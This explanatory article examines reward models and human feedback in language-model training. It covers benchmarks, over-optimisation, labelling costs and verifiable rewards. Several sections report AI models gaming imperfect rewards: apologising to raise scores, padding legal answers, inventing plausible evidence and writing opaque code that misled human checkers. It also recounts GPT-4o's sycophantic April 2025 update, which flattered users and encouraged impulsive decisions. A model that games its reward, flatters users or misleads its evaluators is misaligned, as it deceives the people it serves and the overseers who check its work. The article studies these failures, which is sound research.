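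The reward models, which date from 2025, had clearly learned a good deal about correctness, and later ones may do better. The best one chose the accurate reply in about five factual questions out of six. It was weakest on precise instructions, where in one case out of three it gave the highest score to a reply that broke the rule. Each of those requests had only one added constraint. The requests in IF-RewardBench had far more, and dedicated reward models ranked the replies to them little better than chance.

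Faulty ratings can't explain all of these errors. Reward models also learn from labels from programs and AI judges, and part of their ability comes from the language model they are built on. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a small Qwen model did better in maths than much larger ones built on Llama, whichever preference data they were trained on. A reward model that can't solve a problem will have trouble recognising the correct answer, however accurate its training labels were.

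#### Test accuracy and training results

A reward model's higher score on such a test doesn't guarantee a better language model. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of using reward models. In the first, best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N replies and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With N set to 16, the accuracy of 113 reward models on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with results on tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

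In the second, they used 17 reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Training with any decent reward model raised the language model's average on nine tests from 54.1 to roughly 60, whether the reward model had scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. But some of the highest-scoring reward models helped much less, mainly because they had been built from a different fine-tuned version of Llama than the language model. Results were also worse when a reward model had been trained on a different set of requests.

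The rise from 54 to 60 is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, since training on a reward learned from preferences made the model more accurate on tests that don't measure preference. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because preference labels can also come from AI judges.

Other researchers have found a weak or even negative link between reward model accuracy and training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models on the original RewardBench, those with higher scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with reward models that reason before giving a score. They beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained a language model against them.

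### Training too hard against an imperfect reward

A small blind spot can explain why a reward model does well on a test and badly in training. Suppose a language model gives a confident wrong answer 5% of the time, and the reward model scores those answers above all others. On a random sample of replies, the reward model will look accurate. But if the developer generates 16 replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that a confident wrong answer is among them, and so gets chosen, is

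1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56

With 64 replies it is 0.96. Choosing the highest-scoring reply is also a way of searching for the reward model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning does the same, and it changes the language model so that the mistakes it finds become more common.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model apologised more and more, its reward rose, and the training run collapsed.

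#### The usual curve

Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard experiment in 2023. They used one fixed reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised against the smaller ones. Because the fixed model could score any reply, they could track the "true" reward throughout.

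They measured how much they had optimised by KL divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives every reply the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities move apart. For best-of-N sampling, the conventional value is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing from 16 replies gives 1.8 and choosing from 8,192 gives 8.0. The true reward at first rose with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off and fell.

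Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far more comparisons postpone the fall. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among replies, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the developer could gain by optimising harder. If the term with M is smaller, optimising harder can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

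Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the limit set by the data means raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power, so 600 comparisons would have to become about 130 billion.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of truth and trained much smaller ones on M of its choices, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then used the smaller models to choose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new requests, and recorded the highest true reward reached. For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data are stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

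They repeated the test with random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. The peak still followed nearly the same law, though less closely, as expected when errors have no consistent direction.

This experiment did not include raters who approve of false answers. The small reward models went wrong because they had limited data and were simpler than the model they imitated, so over-optimisation would remain a danger even if raters never made mistakes. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a language model, and they leave tests with human preferences and real training to future work.

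#### When quality doesn't fall

An imperfect reward doesn't always make a model worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. All of its scores are wrong, but it puts every reply in the right order, so picking the highest-scoring reply can't do harm. Errors do harm when they favour replies that optimisation can produce more of. A bonus for confident replies is one such error, because a model can easily become more confident.

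In other cases quality falls almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a proxy reward and compared it with the original on 320 questions it hadn't seen. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and corrected only four of the original's mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a set of 84 questions, accuracy dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, when the divergence was still tiny. A limit on divergence would have had to be extremely strict to prevent this.

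Replacing the overall score with a checklist doesn't rule out the problem. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the independent measure of quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the checklist score used for training kept rising to 72%.

### Can training make errors harder for people to see?

In these experiments, a model learns to write replies that a reward model overrates, but a person reading them might notice at once that they had become worse. It would be more worrying if the replies misled people too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in the 2024 study that distinguished the oracle, human and proxy rewards. Their models are old and small, with about seven billion parameters each, but few other studies have measured how training a model affects people's ability to judge its replies.

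#### The two tasks

In one reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer. The researchers trained the model in two separate runs, one using a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and the other using one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments.

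The other task was programming. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they imitated the way people check programs. In a pilot study, participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

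To see the effect on people, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. The programmers had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. A programmer earned between $1 for a confident wrong verdict and $9 for a confident correct one.

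#### What changed after training

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, rose by 23.5 and 24.1 percentage points on reading and by 18.3 percentage points on programming. After training with the task-specific reward, readers gave the wrong verdict more than half the time.

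The false positive rates come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This makes the comparison fair but leaves only about 100 questions in each setting, so the exact size of the increases is uncertain by several points. Increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Carelessness doesn't explain them either, because readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

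One explanation is that the trained model's errors were harder to spot. In the reading task, both the original and trained models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more plausible, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. In the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so people gave up on reading it and relied on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that a participant wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but looked worse because it failed the participant's first test.

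Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people much less, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause. The researchers blame the gap between the training reward and correctness.

### The objection from the code

Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI wanted to build on this study and first inspected its code. They concluded that the reading experiment was too unrealistic to support the study's main claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

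Their first objection is that the reward model was never given the passage. It scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper does not point out that the passage is missing.

The second objection is that the model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a model can still learn to be persuasive even though it can't learn to answer correctly. When the critics reran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as in the original study. The trained model also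 chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, which required a newer base model, Llama 3.1, because the original couldn't process texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training with a reward learned from Arena votes raised accuracy to about 70%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%.

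#### Limits of the rerun

The critics reran only one of the three settings, reading with Arena votes. For programming, they found that the original study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the critics didn't test whether it did.

The critics also changed several things at once. When they kept the new base model and instructions but shortened the passages again, accuracy fell back almost to chance, which confirms that the missing text mattered a great deal. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so something about the older model or its instructions must have contributed to it. The critics didn't establish what that was.

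They also did not repeat the study with people, so they did not measure the false positive rate in the rerun. A model that is right 70% of the time may still be more convincing than before in the 30% of cases where it is wrong.

#### The reply

The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately. Real raters can't check a long document in a few minutes, and a reward model without the passage was meant to imitate that flawed supervision. They added that many training systems shorten long texts, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so.

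The reply has some merit, because a rater with three minutes could read perhaps only a fifth of a 5,000-token passage, which is roughly 3,800 words and takes about a quarter of an hour to read. But raters would still have more information than the reward model that stood in for them. They could also look up a quotation to see whether the passage contains it, and this alone would expose many of the model's inventions. The model therefore gained more reward by inventing material than it would have under human supervision.

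#### What survives

The critics disputed how the models became persuasive, not how people responded to them, so the human measurements still hold. When a model trains on a reward that can't detect errors, its errors can also become harder for people to detect, even when those people are looking for errors and earn more for finding them. The programming result is better supported than the reading result because its reward accepted wrong programs in much the same way as the participants did, while nobody has shown that the shortened texts caused the effect in the reading experiment.

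The evidence that ordinary RLHF does this, and by 18 to 24 percentage points, is now much weaker. In the corrected run, a reward model trained on volunteers' votes, which nobody had checked for accuracy, made a language model considerably more accurate when both models could see the evidence. Ratings that miss some errors can still train a model to be correct, provided that the model is able to answer correctly and that doing so improves its ratings.

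### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure at OpenAI involved a different kind of feedback. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

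According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and it probably amplified the shift.

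A paid rater judges replies to somebody else's request, usually with instructions about what to value. A user chooses whether to click thumbs-up, has no instructions, and is reacting to a reply about her own plans or quarrel. She has more reason than a stranger to like a reply that takes her side. The episode is therefore evidence about users' reactions and provides little evidence about the accuracy of trained raters. OpenAI doesn't say how much of its primary signal came from raters, but if the signal included their judgements, those judgements had helped keep flattery down.

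It is also unclear how much the buttons contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more generally that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of its training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the update to be the first to use such data as an additional reward, and thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

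The update's test results are a clear example of systematic error. Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small share of its users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which replies they chose, and how much they used the model. The results were good, but the training had rewarded the model partly for getting thumbs-up, so a test that counted them was bound to look favourable whether or not the replies had improved. A larger trial would have had the same bias while making the company more confident in the results.

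A few experienced testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check their impression against, and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add such tests and to let testers' concerns block a release even when trial results look good.

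## What does human feedback cost, and why does the cost recur?

When raters miss errors, a developer can pay for better ratings from people who know more or take longer. Her total spending depends on the price of each rating and how often she has to buy new ones. She has to buy new ones because a preference rating covers one pair of replies, and the next version of the model will write different replies.

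### The work behind one skill

Suppose a developer wants her model to write short public notices with many constraints, like the one for the puppet workshop. Before anyone can rate a notice, she needs guidelines for questions that raters would otherwise answer differently, such as whether a heading counts towards the word limit, whether "half that for little brothers" is a second price, and whether a charming but incorrect notice can ever be rated above a correct one. Lambert describes such instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

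Next she recruits raters, either directly or through a company that supplies them. She tests the candidates on notices with known correct verdicts, called gold labels, which someone careful has to produce first. In a step called calibration, the successful candidates all rate the same trial batch, compare their answers and discuss disagreements until they apply the guidelines the same way.

She can start collecting comparisons only after that. While the raters work, auditors re-check a sample and send poor work back. She then fits a reward model, trains the language model and tests whether its notices have improved. If they haven't, the cause could be the guidelines, the raters, the reward model or the training, and she may have to redo the work on any of them.

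In an account of buying such data that is current to 2026, Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which the supplier delivers a batch every week for six weeks. The first weeks are for further calibration, and the developer should expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches. The developer hopes the data will improve the model by week four or five. A team that is new to the work may not manage this and may then spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of replies from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reach a final model, and calls this "just the cost of doing business".

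The supply of good raters is limited too. According to Lambert, suppliers favour large budgets and famous customers, and developers have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead and can't always postpone the work if their model is late. Lambert also reports that some suppliers delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. This is one practitioner's view of a secretive market. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) notes that the developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay for human ratings.

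### Why one round is rarely enough

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons for its chat models, in weekly batches. For each comparison, a rater wrote a request, saw replies from two variants of the model, chose one, and said how much better it was.

#### A new skill

Touvron and colleagues treated helpfulness and safety as separate rating tasks, each with its own guidelines. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, may be helpful but not safe. For the safety task, the researchers told raters to concentrate on requests designed to provoke bad replies and to record whether each reply was safe.

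The researchers also fitted a separate reward model for each goal, then tested both on both kinds of comparison.

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy on safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The helpfulness model was nearly as good as the safety model at predicting safety choices, but the safety model was poor at predicting helpfulness choices. Judgements about one skill can therefore carry over to another, but developers can't rely on it. The test may overstate this transfer, because each model had trained on some comparisons of the other kind.

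Helpfulness and safety are broad goals that the same raters could probably judge after reading different instructions. Tax advice, Portuguese poetry and database code are harder to cover with one group of raters, because each needs people who know the subject, guidelines that settle its particular disputes, and gold labels for testing the raters.

#### A changed model

Ratings can also lose value when the skill stays the same. As the Llama 2 chat models improved, their replies changed, and Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on replies unlike those it learned from. They therefore collected new comparisons of replies from the latest models before each round of tuning, and trained five successive versions this way. Such comparisons are on-policy data, a term Lambert uses loosely to include replies from the current family of models, not only the exact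 version in training.

Old comparisons may not help once the language model's mistakes change. Suppose an early model regularly writes 170 words for the museum's notice when the limit is 120. The raters' choices train the reward model to give long notices lower scores, and the language model learns to stop at 120. The language model now makes a subtler mistake, such as giving a second price in words. This mistake decided hardly any of the old comparisons, so the reward model has learned little about it.

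The same thing can happen within a single training run. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a language model's replies start to differ from those its reward model was fitted to as soon as training starts. They tried replacing the reward model with another language model that scored every new reply from 1 to 10. For comparison, they trained a model in the usual way, with a reward model fitted to the choices of an AI judge of the same size. People preferred the summaries from the directly scored model 60% of the time. Direct scoring needs no fresh human ratings, but the trained model depends entirely on how well the AI judge scores.

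Developers routinely collect fresh preference data, but Lambert says the need for it is not well documented. He infers it partly from developers' reports that several rounds of training helped, and partly from experiments by Malik and colleagues, in which reward models worked less well when they came from a different version of the language model. Several rounds could also help because they add data. Touvron and colleagues found that their reward models were still improving with more comparisons when the team stopped collecting them, so they had reason to keep buying comparisons even if the old ones stayed useful.

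### An illustrative budget

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 comparisons for one skill. Three raters judge each pair, a judgement takes ten minutes, and an hour of a rater's time costs $40. She pays

10,000 × 3 × (10/60) × $40 = $200,000

or $20 a comparison. Suppose also that a programmer could write code checkers for the same skill for $40,000, and that running them costs almost nothing. The developer recovers that money after

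$40,000 / $20 = 2,000 comparisons

On the full 10,000 she saves $160,000. If she needs another 10,000 for her next model, she saves all $200,000, because the checkers work unchanged on the new replies.

All of these numbers are assumptions, and the break-even point moves a long way when they change.

| Assumption | Saving per comparison | Comparisons needed to recover $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters, 10 minutes, $40 an hour | $20.00 | 2,000 |
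| One rater, 1 minute, $40 an hour | $0.67 | 60,000 |
| Three raters, 50 minutes, $40 an hour | $100.00 | 400 |
| Three raters, 10 minutes, $250 an hour | $125.00 | 320 |
| Checkers shorten each judgement from 10 minutes to 7, at $40 an hour | $6.00 | about 6,700 |

OpenAI's contractors took about fifty minutes to review a program, and the experts who judged replies to image questions for Multimodal RewardBench cost $250 an hour. The last row is the most realistic for the museum, because code can check only some of its constraints and somebody still has to read the notice.

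The example leaves out many costs. The $20 covers only raters' time, not the guidelines, recruitment, calibration, audits or the supplier's profit. If the developer has to discard a fifth of the comparisons, each usable one costs $25. The $40,000 doesn't cover testing the checkers or fixing their mistakes, such as when some required more bullet points than the request did. A new type of constraint also needs a new checker.

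A word counter doesn't provide the information that raters' choices contain about which notice families would enjoy. The break-even point therefore applies only to the part of a rater's work that code can take over.

### Prices that researchers have reported

Researchers have published figures from a tenth of a cent to nearly a dollar per comparison, partly because they measure different things.

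#### An estimate from price lists

Lee and colleagues estimated that a preference label, here a choice between two summaries of a Reddit post, cost $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from an AI. For the human label, they applied Google Cloud's price for classifying text, about $0.11 per 50 words, to the 304 words in an average post and its two summaries. For the AI label, they took GPT-4's price for 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, and doubled it because they asked every question twice, swapping the order of the summaries.

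Both figures are estimates rather than recorded expenses. Lee's team trained on human labels from existing public collections, and they acknowledge that their estimate omits the training of raters, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge. Raghavendra and colleagues later cited $0.67 as what the labels had cost Lee's team, although that figure was calculated from a price list.

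AI labels have since become much cheaper. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $2.50 per million tokens for GPT-4o in February 2025. At that rate, the input for one of the Reddit labels would cost about $0.004. Their AI preference labels for school mathematics cost $0.0011 each.

#### Cheap labels that were often wrong

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) paid 6.3 yuan, or about 90 US cents, for three people to compare one pair of replies. Using GPT-3.5 to judge all nine replies to a request cost 0.32 yuan. Nine replies make 36 pairs, so human labels for the same request would cost 227 yuan at that price, although the paper gives a figure of about 150. On either figure, human labels cost several hundred times as much as GPT-3.5's.

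However, a cheap AI judge is useful only if it is accurate. When human evaluators checked samples of the judge's choices, they agreed with 78% on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. The last two figures are close to chance. The judge tended to favour detailed, attractive replies over correct ones.

Li and colleagues trained a language model on these labels and had people evaluate it on 240 requests. People preferred its replies to the original model's more often than before, but the share of replies they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, mainly because more of them were incorrect. The drop amounts to only about 11 requests, but preference and correctness did move in opposite directions.

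The researchers then gave the judge the answer keys for mathematics and multiple-choice questions and had it separate right answers from wrong ones before comparing anything else. Its accuracy rose to 80% and 82%, while the price rose only to 0.35 yuan per request. The model they trained on the new labels produced satisfactory replies slightly more often than the original. But the 0.35 yuan doesn't include the cost of the answer keys. Public datasets often come with them, but Li and colleagues note that people have to write them for private datasets.

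#### Time instead of money

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *MM-RLHF* that more than 50 annotators and eight experts spent two months on about 30,000 questions, most of them about images, and produced 120,000 comparisons. Image questions that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each on average, so the 9,575 in the dataset alone required at least 1,270 hours of work.

The annotators scored each reply for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, explained their scores, and ranked all the replies. They wrote a correct reply if every one was poor, and made a bad one by inserting errors if every one was good. Zhang and colleagues considered people necessary because GPT-4o did much worse than human experts at comparing replies to these questions.

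A low price can also reflect easier work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, estimate that each comparison checked by people cost them $0.10 to $0.70. A check took ten seconds to five minutes. The annotators prioritized pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on.

| Source | Year | Task | Human cost | AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
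| Lee and colleagues | 2023 prices | Choose between two short summaries | $0.67 a comparison | $0.06 a comparison |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Compare replies in Chinese and English | 6.3 yuan a pair, for three annotators | 0.32–0.35 yuan for nine replies |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | Score, explain and rank long replies about images | Over 8 minutes a question | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | Check existing comparisons with the help of AI tools | $0.10–0.70 a comparison | – |
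| Raghavendra and colleagues | 2025 | Compare solutions to school mathematics problems | – | $0.0011 a comparison |

Converting these figures to dollars per comparison wouldn't make them comparable. They differ in whether they cover one rater or three, a pair or a whole set of replies, and a list price or an expense, and they reflect wages in different countries. The researchers also didn't measure accuracy in a common way, so nobody can calculate the cost of a correct label from these figures. The illustrative $20 is far above the prices in the table because it assumes three people each spend ten minutes on a pair. A rater who spends one minute at the same hourly rate costs 67 cents, but she is unlikely to check five constraints in two replies in that time.

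### How far a little careful labelling can go

The argument that feedback is a recurring cost assumes that developers can't do much with old ratings. Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI offer the strongest evidence against that assumption. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. The comparisons varied widely in quality, and over 99% involved requests or replies that language models had written. People checked a small part of the data, and software extended their judgements to the rest.

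In the first stage, language models described each request, including what a good reply would need. Annotators corrected these descriptions and decided which reply was better. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run to see whether it worked. They could also consult language models, but they made the final decision.

The researchers then tested a reward model on these human-checked pairs to find its weak spots. Whenever it chose the wrong reply, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. When the model gave the right reply a probability p, the system fetched 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so it fetched four pairs when p was 0.6 and one when p was 0.95. A group of AI judges labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers repeated this process eight times.

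The second stage used no people. The researchers trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair from the remaining pool if its original label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. In the end they kept 26 million of the 40 million comparisons. When people checked samples from this reward-model filtering, they agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed.

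#### What the human checks added

The largest standard model from this project, with eight billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models. The best earlier open model had nearly nine times as many parameters and averaged 73.8. With an earlier version of the dataset, training on 290,000 selected comparisons was enough to beat that older model, while 12 million unselected ones brought almost no improvement.

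How people worked made a large difference. In one experiment, the researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0, then had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Average score of the resulting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written descriptions of what a good reply needs | 72.1 |
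| The full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The first condition, which resembles an ordinary preference rating, barely helped. In a separate experiment, AI judges without human guidance added only 0.1 points. After all eight rounds of the first stage, the version without human guidance had reached 74.5 and the version with it 83.0. Human judgement was evidently still worth paying for in 2025, if the annotators had the means to check what they were judging. The AI judges were models from that year or earlier, and Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to test the newest reasoning models on the whole task.

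The researchers also relabelled their human-checked pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones. On objective questions, people without language-model tools matched the old labels 81% of the time, language models alone 75%, and people and models together 87%. On subjective questions the figures were 76%, 63% and 77%, so AI tools made almost no difference to how often people matched the old labels.

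But the original labels came from people who had used such tools. Any method with the same tools therefore has an advantage, since it may repeat the tools' mistakes. For objective questions, a language model had often marked each reply as correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it, so some of the agreement may reflect annotators deferring to the model.

#### What the low price leaves out

Liu and colleagues report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, these would cost between $8,000 and $82,000. Elsewhere they say people checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, which would still be under 2% of the final dataset.

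Some of the researchers labelled data without pay to speed up the work, and the price of a human check excludes the AI judges, the computing, and whatever other people had spent on the 40 public sources. The paper's advice for a team with $50,000 also underestimates the cost. It suggests spending $25,000 on 50,000 human checks and $25,000 on 500,000 AI labels at five cents each, which uses up the budget. But it also includes several million automatically filtered pairs at one cent each, which would add tens of thousands of dollars.

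#### Does reuse end the recurring cost?

One reward model can serve many skills. The same model did well on tests of mathematics, knowledge, safety and resistance to attractive but wrong replies. It also worked on language models for which nobody had collected special ratings. When the researchers used it to train versions of Llama and Qwen, the average score on four tests of chat ability rose from 33.2 to 40.9 for Llama and from 40.0 to 52.3 for Qwen. Of the four versions trained with two older reward models from the same company, three gained less and one, a version of Llama, fell to 31.6.

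This result weakens the claim that every new model needs its own comparisons. Touvron and colleagues also kept older public data alongside their own for Llama 2 and saw no harm. But neither result rules out a benefit from fresh comparisons, and a developer competing with other companies may pay for a small improvement.

Developers can also reuse data only for skills that somebody has already covered. Requests for information and code make up 73% of the Skywork dataset, creative writing makes up 4%, and more than 95% of the comparisons are in English. The model scored lowest on precise instructions in RewardBench 2. A developer who wants reliable notices for museums would find little in the dataset to reuse.

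She might not need much new data, however. Raghavendra and colleagues trained small language models on one skill at a time, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, and varied the mix of model answers to imitate and comparisons. For summaries, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples that were one quarter model answers worked as well as 20,000 that were three quarters model answers. If every example cost $20, the better mix would save $300,000. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only model answers worked best. The researchers used one fixed dataset per run, so they didn't test how soon a developer would need to replace it. Their mathematics examples also came from a language model instead of human experts.

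### Do expert checklists remove the cost or move it?

A preference rating applies only to a particular pair of replies, but a checklist written for a request can be reused. Once an expert has listed what a good answer must contain, an AI judge can apply the list to any number of replies, including those from future models.

If an expert who charges $100 an hour needs half an hour to write and test a checklist, the checklist costs $50, as much as two and a half comparisons in the illustrative budget. A developer who trains on 16 replies to the request in each of five rounds uses the checklist 80 times, at about 63 cents a reply plus the price of the AI judge. But if she wants 10,000 different requests, she needs 10,000 checklists, which cost $500,000, while comparing one pair of replies to each request costs $200,000. Checklists save money when a developer uses the same requests many times,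 but may cost more when she needs many different ones.

A language model can draft the guidelines for judging each pair more cheaply than a person can. In a sample of 500 comparisons from the Skywork project, people rated the AI-written guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. That is good enough for a draft, but someone who knows the subject still has to identify any missing requirements. Reviewing a list of requirements probably takes less time than writing one, though a reviewer can overlook a missing requirement as easily as a rater can overlook a response's failure to meet one.

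Some of the expense also moves to the AI judge, which the developer has to test on each kind of work. The test by Peng and colleagues took 500 hours of labelling, which would cost $20,000 at $40 an hour, and experts would charge more. The developer also has to revise checklists when a model learns to satisfy them without doing the task well, as in the medical experiment, where the checklist score kept rising after quality had started to fall.

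A mistake in a checklist also affects more judgments than a mistake in a rating. A rater who overlooks the date in the sock notice gets one comparison wrong, but if the expert forgets to list the ban on dates, the AI judge will pass every notice that includes a date, in every round of training, until somebody corrects the list.

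## Can a model be trained on checks instead of ratings?

A developer who can check replies can use the result of the check as the training reward, without collecting ratings or fitting a reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It became popular for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run tests. It also suits requirements such as word limits and bullet points, which a program can check too.

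### Rewarding a notice with code

The developer takes an ordinary request, such as a museum's request for a notice about a puppet workshop, and adds constraints. She needs a code checker for each constraint that code can check. In the museum's request, code can check every constraint except tone, although it can miss a price or date written without digits.

The model then writes several replies to the same request. Each checker returns 1 if a reply meets its constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is the weighted sum:

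reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Here each c is a checker's verdict and each w is the weight the developer gives to that constraint. Suppose she gives each of the museum's four checkers a weight of 1, and the model writes four notices. The plain notice earns 4. The sock notice loses a point for its date and earns 3. A third notice has 131 words and a date, so it loses two points and earns 2. A fourth has one bullet point too many and earns 3.

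The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 3 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the plain notice has an advantage of +1.41, the 131-word notice −1.41, and the other two 0. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the museum cares most about the date, the developer can double the weight on the date check. The sock notice's advantage then falls to −0.45, regardless of how charming people find it.

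A reply is correct only if it meets every constraint, but a weighted sum also gives credit for partial success, because fully correct replies can be too rare to train on. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on requests with up to twelve constraints. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. At that rate, about 39% of groups of 16 replies would contain no fully correct reply. If only full success earned a reward, every reply in such a group would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from it.

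### Does the training carry over to new constraints?

A model trained on word limits might learn to follow instructions in general, or only to count words. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) set out to learn which. The most popular test of precise instruction following, IFEval, has only 25 types of constraint, and many models score above 80% on it. The researchers suspected that models had become too closely fitted to those types. They wrote 29 new types for training and 58 others for a new test, IFBench, which adds them to 300 requests from real users. One constraint requires two statements for every question. People checked that each constraint made sense with its request.

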